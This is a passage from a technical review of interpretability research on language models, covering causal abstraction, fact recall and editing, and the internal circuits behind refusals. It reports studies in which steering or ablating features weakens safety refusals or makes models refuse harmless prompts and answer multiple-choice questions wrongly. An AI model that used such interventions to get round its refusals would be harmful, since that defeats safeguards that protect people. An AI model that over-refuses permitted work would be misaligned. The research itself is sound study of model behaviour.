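The researcher also has to find the activations that represent each variable. A method called distributed alignment search learns where to look. It uses a reversible function $\phi$ to re-express the activations $\mathbf{h}$ as two parts, $\mathbf{v}$ for the variable and $\mathbf{r}$ for everything else. It then exchanges only $\mathbf{v}$ and converts the result back:

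$$\phi(\mathbf{h}) = (\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{r}), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \phi^{-1}(\mathbf{v}_{\text{source}}, \mathbf{r}_{\text{base}})$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version, $\phi$ can only rotate the activations, so the variable must correspond to a set of directions.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives two pairs of objects and returns "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. The researchers could not find groups of neurons that represented these intermediate results, but they found the results after rotating the network's activation space.

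### Mappings that can fit almost anything

With a flexible enough $\phi$, this test becomes almost meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that:

- no layer loses information about the input;
- at every layer, some activations would produce each possible answer;
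- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables.

If the activations preserve both full prompts, an unrestricted mapping can in effect identify the prompts, compute the algorithm's answer, and output activations that produce that answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the test attributes to the network.

The theorem covers networks that solve the task, but the experiments also included networks that don't. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task that requires choosing between two names. They tried to align each model with an algorithm that has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet flexible mappings could align the algorithm with models of every size. These mappings reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

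Rotations were much less permissive. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability during training and was nearly perfect only once training was complete. An eight-layer nonlinear mapping was almost perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear mappings. But this assumes that models represent the relevant variables linearly, and there is evidence that some networks don't. A researcher may therefore miss a real mechanism under this restriction, but may find one that isn't there without it.

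Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even grant that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping lets a researcher control its answers. But they argue that a good explanation also has to predict what the network will do on new inputs. If someone solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, the same method should work with arrows. A mapping that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect this.

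One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. A flexible mapping had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. Testing it on new prompts that reused the training names would not have revealed this problem. For state capitals, the equivalent would be to fit the mapping on some states and test it on others.

Even linear mappings can find a variable that the model doesn't use. In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues described in *Parasite Features* how a mapping can do this by combining a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found such parasite features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

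Their main example is a model that chooses between "is" and "are" correctly but also has a neuron that records the subject's gender and affects nothing. Suppose the neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", while a separate activation is −0.5 for singular subjects and produces "are" whenever it is positive. A mapping selects the diagonal between these two activations as its variable. Exchanging that variable from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence adds 1 to both activations:

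$$(-1,\ -0.5) + (1,\ 1) = (0,\ 0.5)$$

The second activation is now positive, so the model writes "are". The experiment seems to show that gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. An earlier illusion, described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, depended on a direction that is inactive on normal text. Here the model does use the direction that controls the verb, so checking that the direction is active would not expose the problem.

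This objection applies less to the California swap than to a learned mapping, because Lindsey and colleagues chose the features for their activity and role on the Oakland prompt rather than by searching for features that would produce "Sacramento". But choosing an intervention's strength and layers by their effect on the answer is also a form of fitting.

### Two-step recall across many questions

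Earlier studies had found partial evidence for two-step recall. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 models on questions of this kind and found substantial evidence for recall of the intermediate fact, but only moderate evidence that the models used it to reach the answer. Larger models did better at the first step but not at the second.

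Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggested a reason in *Hopping Too Late*. They found that models worked out the intermediate fact in early layers and took the second step in later ones, which sometimes lacked the knowledge needed for that step. In up to 66% of the cases a model had got wrong, they could find a position where copying activations from a later layer back to an earlier one corrected the answer.

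Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions about state capitals for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the Dallas question, they traced 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. They chose one steering strength per group from a range of −4 to 4, so these results show the effect each group can have at a favourable setting.

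They then studied a single neuron across all 50 questions. Its description was the word "is" in statements about state capitals. In most examples, setting its activation somewhere between zero and twice its normal level could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This fits the two-step account, because blocking the second step should leave the result of the first, which is the state. However, a model that had memorised the link from Dallas to Austin might also know that Dallas is in Texas, so the switch doesn't prove that the model normally uses the state to find the capital.

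Arora, Wu and colleagues automated the whole analysis in *ADAG* (April 2026). Their pipeline measures how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, then uses language models to describe the groups and score the descriptions.

A second model tested the descriptions by using them to predict the groups' measured contributions. On the groups that people had chosen for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions scored about as well as an expert's for inputs, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. For outputs, they scored higher than the expert's, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. These scores measure prediction on the same questions, so they don't replace an intervention.

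The researchers ran the pipeline on all 50 questions and divided the neurons into 64 groups, but reported ablations for only three questions on Llama and one on Qwen3 32B. These ablations set activations to zero, whereas many of the Claude experiments reversed them. The table lists the most likely next tokens after ablating the group most specific to the place and the group for capitals in general.

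| Model and correct answer | Place group ablated | Capital group ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Austin | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1%, "Atlanta" 11.8% | "Texas" 93.4% |
| Llama, Sacramento | "Sacramento" 89.1%, "Los" 7.3% | "California" 87.1% |
| Llama, Atlanta | "Georgia" 75.8%, "Atlanta" 5.5%, "Columbia" 4.9% | "Georgia" 96.5% |
| Qwen, Austin | "O" 66.0%, "S" 16.7%, "Sac" 11.5% | A formatting mark 59.8%, "City" 19.3%, "Dallas" 13.3% |

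The Dallas question gave the clearest result on Llama. Without intervention, the probability of "Austin" was 96.5%. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group lowered that probability sharply and raised the probabilities of tokens that begin other capitals, such as "Oklahoma" for "Oklahoma City". "Austin" was still the top answer, so the group contributes to the answer but isn't strictly necessary for it.

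For Sacramento, ablating the "Los Angeles California" group made little difference. Other neurons may also represent California, the model may have a shortcut, or the group may have little to do with finding the state. Llama seems to get the Atlanta question wrong even without intervention, since it still gave "Georgia" 62.5% and "Atlanta" 33.6% after a group labelled "Jacksonville Florida" was ablated.

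Ablating the capital group made Llama output the name of the state on all three questions. On Qwen, ablating the capital group did not produce "Texas", although ablating the place group produced what look like the beginnings of other capitals. Only one question is reported for Qwen, so it is unclear whether the models differ or the pipeline grouped their neurons differently.

The groups are also a poor test of the middle step, because "Dallas Texas" combines the city with the state. Ablating the group removes both, so it can't show whether the model identifies the state first or goes directly from the city to the answer. If each state appears with only one city, the pipeline has little information for separating city from state. Adding questions about Houston and San Antonio would help, because a "Texas" neuron should matter for all three cities and a "Dallas" neuron for only one.

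### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to find where a model recalls a fact, reasoning that this might be the best place to change the fact permanently. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, then restored activations from a normal run to see which ones brought the right answer back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. They then changed the weights of one of these layers to insert new facts.

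In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared how strongly each layer restored a fact in tracing with how well an edit to that layer replaced it. The tracing results gave essentially no guidance on which layer to edit, and edits could work well in layers where tracing had not located the fact. The two measures were related for one variant of the editing task, but even there, the choice of layer predicted an edit's success much better than the tracing result did.

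This undermines both the use of causal tracing to choose where to edit and the inference that a successful edit shows where the model originally stored the fact. An edit adds new information, which later layers may use wherever it enters the residual stream. For example, an edited early layer could write "Seattle" strongly enough to override a middle layer that still retrieves "Paris".

The finding is compatible with the patching results. Restoring an activation can show that it carries information the model uses on that prompt, even if changing the weights that produced it is a poor way to edit the fact. The finding is also compatible with the California swap, which changed activations on one prompt and left the weights unchanged. The swap supports a claim about how Claude reaches its answer, but it doesn't show which weights store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

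Later work suggests that the method used to locate a fact in a model affects how well the fact can be edited. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that select parts of the model by their effect on the output with a method that looks for the parts that retrieve the fact. Edits to the retrieval parts held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question, and the model was less likely to relearn the removed information. Understanding the mechanism can therefore help with editing, even though causal tracing alone was a poor guide.

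In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied whether a successful edit shows that a researcher has found the right location. They searched for the best possible edit at each location and found that edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a location unless equally well-optimised edits fail elsewhere.

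## Refusal: testing why a model declines

A model may decline a request because it lacks the knowledge to answer, or because it was trained to refuse harmful requests. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, call the first kind of refusal "knowledge refusal". Claude 3.5 Haiku often opens both kinds with "I apologize", so the opening doesn't reveal why the model is declining.

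### What the first word measures

The first word is convenient because the model predicts it from the prompt alone, whereas every later word also depends on the reply so far. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, turned it into a score for questions that a model may or may not be able to answer:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t\in\mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

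Here $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ on prompt $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains all other tokens. A negative score predicts that the model will decline. Across ten open models, the prediction matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases on average.

That figure covers replies generated without intervention, and the match can fail after an intervention. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and pushed the activations at the end of the prompt towards refusal. At the highest strength, all 30 replies opened with a typical refusal word, but only 30% were refusals. The rest began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the opening word without changing any activations produced about the same share of refusals, so the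 intervention seems to have controlled little beyond the first word. A graph traced back from the first "I" of a refusal likewise explains only how the reply starts.

### "Can't answer" features that are on by default

Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude guesses "Pickleball". When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologises that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced the first token of this apology. In their graph, features related to sports make the model more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them.

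The "can't answer" features get much of their input from features that are active on chat prompts whatever the question, so the researchers infer that the "can't answer" features are on by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this input, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. Claude can answer questions about Michael Jordan because features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features.

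This account depends on features that are inactive when the model answers. Here are invented inputs to one "can't answer" feature that is active when its total input is above zero:

| Source of input | Batkin prompt | Jordan prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format | +3 | +3 |
| Unfamiliar name | +1 | 0 |
| Known entity or answer | 0 | −5 |
| Total | 4 | −2 |

Attribution graphs normally leave out inactive features, so a graph for "Basketball" would omit this one and its suppression. Adding all of the transcoder's millions of inactive features would be impractical, but the researchers could tell from the Batkin prompt which ones to look for. They traced the inputs to those features on the Jordan prompt, where the features were inactive or weaker, and found the suppression.

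They tested the account by intervening on Claude:

| Intervention | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt | Claude names a sport | It named a seemingly random one, in one case chess |
| Suppress "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt | Claude becomes less willing to answer | It sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
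| Raise "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt | Claude declines | It did not decline |

The first result is good evidence that deciding whether to answer is separate from knowing the answer. The intervention gave Claude no information about Batkin, and Claude produced a guess much like "Pickleball". The second result fits the account less well, because "Underspecified" is an odd reply to a question about Jordan's sport and the effect appeared only sometimes.

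The failed prediction doesn't refute the whole circuit. In the invented example, the "unknown name" features would have to contribute more than 2, over twice their contribution for Batkin, to overcome the suppression on the Jordan prompt. These features might add to a refusal even if they can't cause one. But Lindsey and colleagues report that they generally needed strengths that were high relative to the features' original activations to get interesting effects. They conclude that the circuit captures only part of the mechanism.

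Measuring the "can't answer" features during the failed test would help locate the problem. If they stayed off, the link from the "unknown name" features is weak or the suppression is too strong. If they switched on and Claude still answered "Basketball", something is missing between them and the output.

A similar test had worked in a smaller model. Ferrando and colleagues counted a player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other. Raising the best "unknown entity" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. In one example, it also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.

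They used a strength about twice the size of the entire residual stream at those layers, so this success also required a very large intervention. Their feature seems to act partly by reducing the attention of the heads that retrieve facts about a name. If the researchers held attention fixed in the Claude test, as they usually did, they would have blocked any such effect. That could explain some of the difference, although the models and features differ too.

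The best support for the Claude account comes from a mistake it helps explain. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. When the user asked about Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy, while the "known answer" features were inactive for Batson.

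The account therefore suggests that Claude failed to decline because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it lacked the answer. Strongly suppressing those features made Claude decline the Karpathy question. Raising them on the Batson question made it invent an answer, and the effect grew the further they were raised. These tests used features found on a question about sport to change answers about academic papers, which is some evidence that the circuit is general.

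### Whether other models decline by default

Perhaps only some models decline by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It declined only about a third of the questions about such events that it didn't answer correctly, whereas Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5%.

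The study also searched 32,768 sparse autoencoder features of the Qwen model and found several related to refusal, but none that marked an answer as wrong. It concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default, so it gives a wrong answer when it lacks the fact. Not finding such a feature is weak evidence, since the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations. The difference in refusal rates is stronger evidence, and the study attributes it to how developers trained the models after pretraining.

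Nguyen and colleagues also found a push towards answering in their ten models. They fitted an adjustable gate to each attention head and MLP layer to find the parts that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and selected a median of 5.2% of them. The selected parts that favoured declining tended to come later than those that favoured answering, and were often too weak to reverse the decision. On average, the first-token score favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

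Ablation only partly supports these labels. As expected, removing the parts labelled as favouring declining moved the models towards answering, with 17.1% of decisions changing from declining to answering and 7.8% changing the other way. But removing the parts labelled as favouring answering also moved the models towards answering, with 31.7% of decisions changing to answering and 3.4% changing to declining. The gates sort parts by how differently they contribute on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a part labelled as favouring answering may not push towards an answer on every prompt.

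These results don't directly contradict the Claude circuit. Claude's graph also contains a route that pushes towards naming a sport, and many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions involved no unfamiliar name and were unanswerable because the prompt lacked information. Anyone trying to explain a refusal in another model should check which response is that model's default before looking for "can't answer" features.

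### From a harmful request to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude produced the first "I" in its refusal to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. They then intervened on the main groups of features in the resulting graph. Such interventions can weaken a refusal, which shows that the features contribute to it. But testing one request doesn't establish whether the same features produce other refusals.

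The researchers looked for a more general pattern in two ways. First, they traced connections between features using weights that do not depend on any one prompt. These weights account for how often two features are active together, so that connections between features that rarely co-occur don't dominate. The researchers followed the weights backwards from a general "harmful request" feature to features for particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in computer security, and forwards to refusal features deeper in the model.

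In the second method, the researchers compared graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. They ranked features by average influence and found several dozen that were consistently influential when Claude refused. These features were also strongly connected to one another. The researchers then compared what each feature adds to the model's activations, and found that the features fell loosely into several groups with different meanings. This suggests that refusal involves more than a single yes-or-no signal for harm.

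Features for particular harms are active mostly on ordinary text, while the "harmful request" features are active mainly in chats where a user asks for something inappropriate. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects these to general "harmful request" features, which trigger a refusal.

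The 200 graphs are much better evidence of a recurring pattern than one graph, but they still describe the substitute model. The groups are only weakly separated, and Goel and colleagues showed with their two "green" features that similar meanings are a poor guide to what features do. To show that the groups play different roles, a researcher would have to intervene on each separately and predict how the refusals would differ.

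### One direction or several

In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* gave a much simpler explanation. It identified one direction in the activations of each chat model studied that it calls both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Interfering with this direction weakened refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found more than one such direction. It describes refusal by a cone, which is the set of all directions of the form

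$$\mathbf{r} = \lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \dots + \lambda_n\mathbf{b}_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the basis directions $\mathbf{b}_i$ are at right angles to one another. Every direction in the cone affects refusal. With $n = 1$, this is the single-direction account, but the study found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested.

The two findings are compatible, because showing that one direction can control refusal doesn't rule out others. The same holds when a model declines because it doesn't know the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used different methods to find three directions for this kind of declining in Qwen3-1.7B. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet pushing along any of them made the model open with refusal words. The study did not test whether any of them matches the direction for refusing harmful requests.

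In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusals made for different reasons by computing a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, tasks the model can't perform and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or information.

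Strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, until at high strengths the models refused almost everything. The directions differed in the wording they produced, which a researcher who counted only refusals would have missed. One direction produced statements that the model isn't human, another brief expressions of confusion, and others warnings about harm.

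Weakening had a more specific effect. When Joad and colleagues weakened the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts they should decline for other reasons. This is some of the best evidence that the two kinds of refusal depend on partly different signals. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers also found a small core of features common to all 11 kinds of refusal, plus many specific to one or a few.

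A single direction may therefore be a reasonable description of how to change the rate of refusal but a poor one of how a model comes to refuse. Many features can contribute to one shared signal, and intervening on that signal would hide the differences among them.

### Multiple-choice questions with a harmful purpose

In November 2025, Goel and colleagues studied two-choice questions with known right answers, which avoid the problem of recognising a refusal. A statement that the user intended harm cut Claude's accuracy on the 129 questions from 100% to 48.1%. The researchers looked inside the model to choose among three explanations for the drop.

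The first explanation is that the harmful statement changed which answer the model represents as correct. Claude has a "correct answer" feature that is normally more active on the right option. With the harmful statement, the feature was weaker overall but was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, which largely rules out this explanation.

The second explanation is that the model selects the right option and a late layer then switches the letter. Certain attention heads normally attend to the right option and carry its letter forward. If the switch happened after these heads, they should still have attended more to the right option. Instead, they attended about equally to both options, and often slightly more to the wrong one. The problem therefore arises while these heads are selecting an answer, or earlier.

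The third explanation is that features related to refusal interfere with these heads. An ordinary attribution graph takes attention as given, so the researchers built on a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Apart from what the features fail to capture, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

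$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a^{(i)}\, f_b^{(j)}\, w_{ab}$$

Here $f_a^{(i)}$ is the activation of feature $a$ at the attending position $i$ (the query side), and $f_b^{(j)}$ is the activation of feature $b$ at position $j$, which $i$ may attend to (the key side). The weight $w_{ab}$ is fixed for each head, and a negative weight means the pair reduces attention.

On normal questions, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer pairs with "correct answer" features to draw the head's attention to the right option. This still happens with the harmful statement, but a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" on the query side also pairs with features for harmful content on the key side, which lowers the right option's score. Suppose the first pair adds 3 to that score and the second subtracts 4, while the wrong option scores −0.5. The right option then scores −1, so the head attends more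 to the wrong one.

"Refuse and redirect" seems to direct the model's attention away from harmful content, and the model seems to lose the correct answer because it is in the same place. At one of the heads, the feature's interaction with the harm features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Its interaction with the "correct answer" features was negligible, so the weights did not support the more obvious explanation the researchers had considered, that it acts against those features directly.

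Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93% (about 120 of 129 questions), and attention shifted back towards the right option. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads gave the same result. This narrower test supports the claim about attention because it leaves the feature's other effects in place.

This design is stronger than a single graph because it covers 129 pairs of prompts, so one unusual question can't determine the result. The researchers could also test the rival explanations against each other with measurements inside the model. Finally, the intervention raised accuracy on two-choice questions from chance to 93%. Disrupting a model can easily stop it from refusing, but random disruption is very unlikely to restore correct answers this often.

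Tests on the harm features gave less clear results. Suppressing the harm feature on the right option did not consistently restore the answer. Raising it on the wrong option, which should drive attention away from that option, restored accuracy to 81%, but required intervening at more and earlier layers. Goel and colleagues suggest that several features represent harm, so suppressing one leaves the others. They also found that parts of the activations that their features don't capture interact with "refuse and redirect".

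About 7% of the questions stayed wrong after the main intervention, and in about 7% of cases the "correct answer" feature had favoured the wrong option. If these are the same questions, which would be easy to check, the heads may be working normally again and fetching the option that the model marks as correct.

The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and they report no test on questions that weren't used to find the feature. Suppressing the feature on new questions, and suppressing random features at the same strength for comparison, would address this. Before chat training, the base model got all 129 questions right even with the harmful statements, so the behaviour appeared during later training. It is unclear whether that training created the mechanism or extended one the base model already had.

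## Where attribution graphs say more than the evidence

An ordinary attribution graph would have missed the "refuse and redirect" mechanism that Goel and colleagues found, but its arrows could still have led all the way from the question to the answer. Many gaps in attribution graphs are unmarked like this, so a reader has to know where to look for them.

### Why a head attended where it did

Asked whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, the answer comes from a feature for text that follows "(b)" and directly from the token "B". That is accurate, but because the graph takes attention patterns as given, it doesn't explain how the model selected 1945 as the right year. The graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt has the same fault.

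The usual sign of this problem is a direct edge from a word in the prompt to the same word in the answer. A reader can check by thinking of a change to the prompt that should alter the answer but keep the copied word. If the question were about the end of the American Civil War, the answer would be "C" even though "(B)" would still be in the prompt, and nothing in the graph gives a reason to expect that change.

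A word can also look unimportant in an attribution graph because it acts mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which the graph omits. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why "National" has minimal influence on the output in the graph for the acronym "DAG". Interventions that freeze the attention patterns can't reveal the omission.

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover attention. Besides splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, they calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. If a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ are in adjacent layers, the contribution of head $h$ is

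$$f_s\,f_t\left(\mathbf{v}_t^{\top}\,W_O^{h}\,W_V^{h}\,\mathbf{v}_s\right)A^{h}_{t,s}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_s$ and $\mathbf{v}_t$ are the features' directions in the residual stream and $A^{h}_{t,s}$ is how much the target's position attends to the source's. Between features that are many layers apart, information can pass through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. To avoid this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. The disadvantage is that edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and may hold only for the prompt under study.

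On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to a title before a first name and record that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads calculate their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

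On the question about the war, the heads attend to tokens where "correct answer" features are active. The researchers could change the model's answer by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option. They couldn't fully explain why the features were active on 1945, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

A third example shows that a graph without attention can lead a reader to the wrong explanation. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence for the obvious explanation, that it recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. In both cases, features on the word "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and the small differences don't explain why the answers differ. Different attention heads carry the information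 in the two prompts, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Adding "red" and suppressing "yellow" in the inputs to these heads' attention changed "Yes" to "No", even at moderate strengths. The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

The extension explains attention scores better than it explains attention itself, because positions compete for each head's attention. If "Sally" has a score of 3 and its only competitor has a score of 1, "Sally" gets 88% of the head's attention. If the competitor's score is 5, "Sally" gets 12%, even though the features that contribute to the score for "Sally" are the same. Kamath and colleagues calculate the scores at every position but still have to find the important competitors by hand.

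Many graphs still lack this extension. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, from April 2026, notes that its graphs leave out how features affect attention patterns. Another remedy is to train the model further so that its attention heads attend to far fewer positions, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did with GPT-2. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. But the explanation describes the retrained GPT-2, and the original may work differently.

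### Errors and collapsed chains

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for password-stealing malware, with much of the request misspelled and in jumbled capitals, and Claude refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the jumbled words are error nodes, which is unsurprising because such text is rare in the transcoder's training data. The researchers therefore couldn't trace the refusal features back to their source. A graph showing only the readable features near the output could still look like an ordinary refusal circuit.

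The number of error nodes in a published graph of Claude is a poor guide to whether the graph overstates the evidence, because Lindsey and colleagues merged all the error nodes at each token into one. They also tagged some nodes of interest to keep them through an extra round of pruning, so a node's presence in these graphs is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems.

The share of influence that comes from errors is a better guide, but readers need to know it for the specific step the explanation depends on, because a graph can have a high completeness score overall even if errors supply nearly all the input to one crucial feature.

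Better transcoders reduce the errors, though recent gains are modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 compared with setting the number for each layer separately. These gains are averages over 100 prompts, so they don't show whether a graph for an unusual prompt will be readable.

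A graph can also have few errors and still misrepresent the order of the model's steps. In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so an early signal becomes relatively weak unless later layers write it again. One cross-layer feature can replace this series of repeated writes, which is why the cross-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" did not show the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features.

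Neither graph score would reveal this, because the hidden steps don't appear as errors. An edge that skips many layers suggests that steps may be missing. A reader can compare the graph with one from per-layer transcoders on the same prompt. If the two graphs disagree, an intervention could help decide between them. If the loop is real, suppressing the Denmark features in the middle layers should weaken the Copenhagen features in later layers.

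### Labels and groups

Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled the feature for 6 + 9 because they judged it by example texts and what came next in them. Their first label was "sum ends in 5", but a feature with that role, unlike one for 6 + 9, should also be active for 7 + 8. A reader can therefore ask whether researchers tested a label on inputs that would distinguish it from the closest alternative.

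They also had trouble telling whether a feature responds to only a few inputs or merely seems to because those inputs are common in the data. They expect such problems to be much worse for refusal. Labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" probably combine features with different, specialised roles.

Even a correct label can make a feature seem more general than it is. Claude's lack of a single "say during" feature is an example of feature splitting, in which training divides one concept among many specific features. In a related problem, feature absorption, specific features take over part of a general one, so a feature for US cities might be inactive for New York and Los Angeles. A reader who compared graphs for Dallas and New York might then wrongly conclude that the model handles the two cities by different mechanisms.

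Feature splitting also makes it harder to tell how far a mechanism generalises. Two prompts may rely on the same mechanism but share few features, so Lindsey and colleagues regard the generalisation they observe as a lower bound. A smaller transcoder has more general features but captures less of the model. Several researchers have proposed Matryoshka autoencoders, which are meant to learn features at different levels of generality.

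Researchers group narrow features by hand, and the grouped graph can show paths that don't exist. Suppose "Dallas" activates one "Texas" feature, and a different "Texas" feature promotes "say Austin". If the two "Texas" features don't affect each other, "Dallas" doesn't influence "say Austin" through these features. But a diagram that combines them into a single "Texas" box would show a complete path.

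Ameisen and colleagues reduce this risk by generally choosing features that promote one another. However, their intervention plots show each group's total activation, which can fall when only one member's activation falls. Someone checking a path should look for a chain of individual features, or measure which members of the middle group change when the first group is suppressed.

A simplified diagram can also omit most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues did not score their simplified diagrams, but Birardi and Paulo report scores for a well-known hand-made diagram of the Dallas prompt, based on Gemma 2 2B. It has 21 features in five groups, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The replacement score means that only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer flows entirely through the features in the diagram. The rest passes through errors or features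 that the diagram leaves out. The diagram therefore can't support the claim that its parts are enough to produce the answer, although the low score doesn't make it wrong.

### From one prompt to a behaviour

Lindsey and colleagues tried to choose which cases to study before running interventions, which helps avoid selecting cases because the interventions worked. But the cases still come from the set of prompts, about a quarter of those tried, for which the graphs gave satisfying insight, so they remain existence proofs.

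The conclusion a reader can draw depends on how the researchers chose the prompts as well as on the interventions:

| Evidence | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| A graph for one prompt | A hypothesis about that prompt |
| Successful interventions on the same prompt | The features contribute to the answer there |
| The same interventions on other hand-picked prompts | The mechanism can operate more widely |
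| The same interventions on a random sample, with failures reported | An estimate of how often the mechanism operates |

Suppose a researcher samples 20 prompts, finds readable graphs for five, and uses interventions to confirm the same mechanism on all five. Reporting a success rate of 100% would be misleading. The mechanism operates on at least five of the 20 prompts, or 25%, and whether it operates on the other 15 is unknown. Even if the interventions had confirmed it on all 20, the true rate across similar prompts could plausibly be as low as 86%, the lower limit at 95% confidence.

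Failing to find a mechanism is even weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because they could easily have missed the relevant computation.

### Weights that apply to every prompt

One way to go beyond individual prompts is to study the connections between features directly. A feature always writes the same vectors and reads the stream in the same way, so part of its effect on another feature doesn't depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this part the virtual weight:

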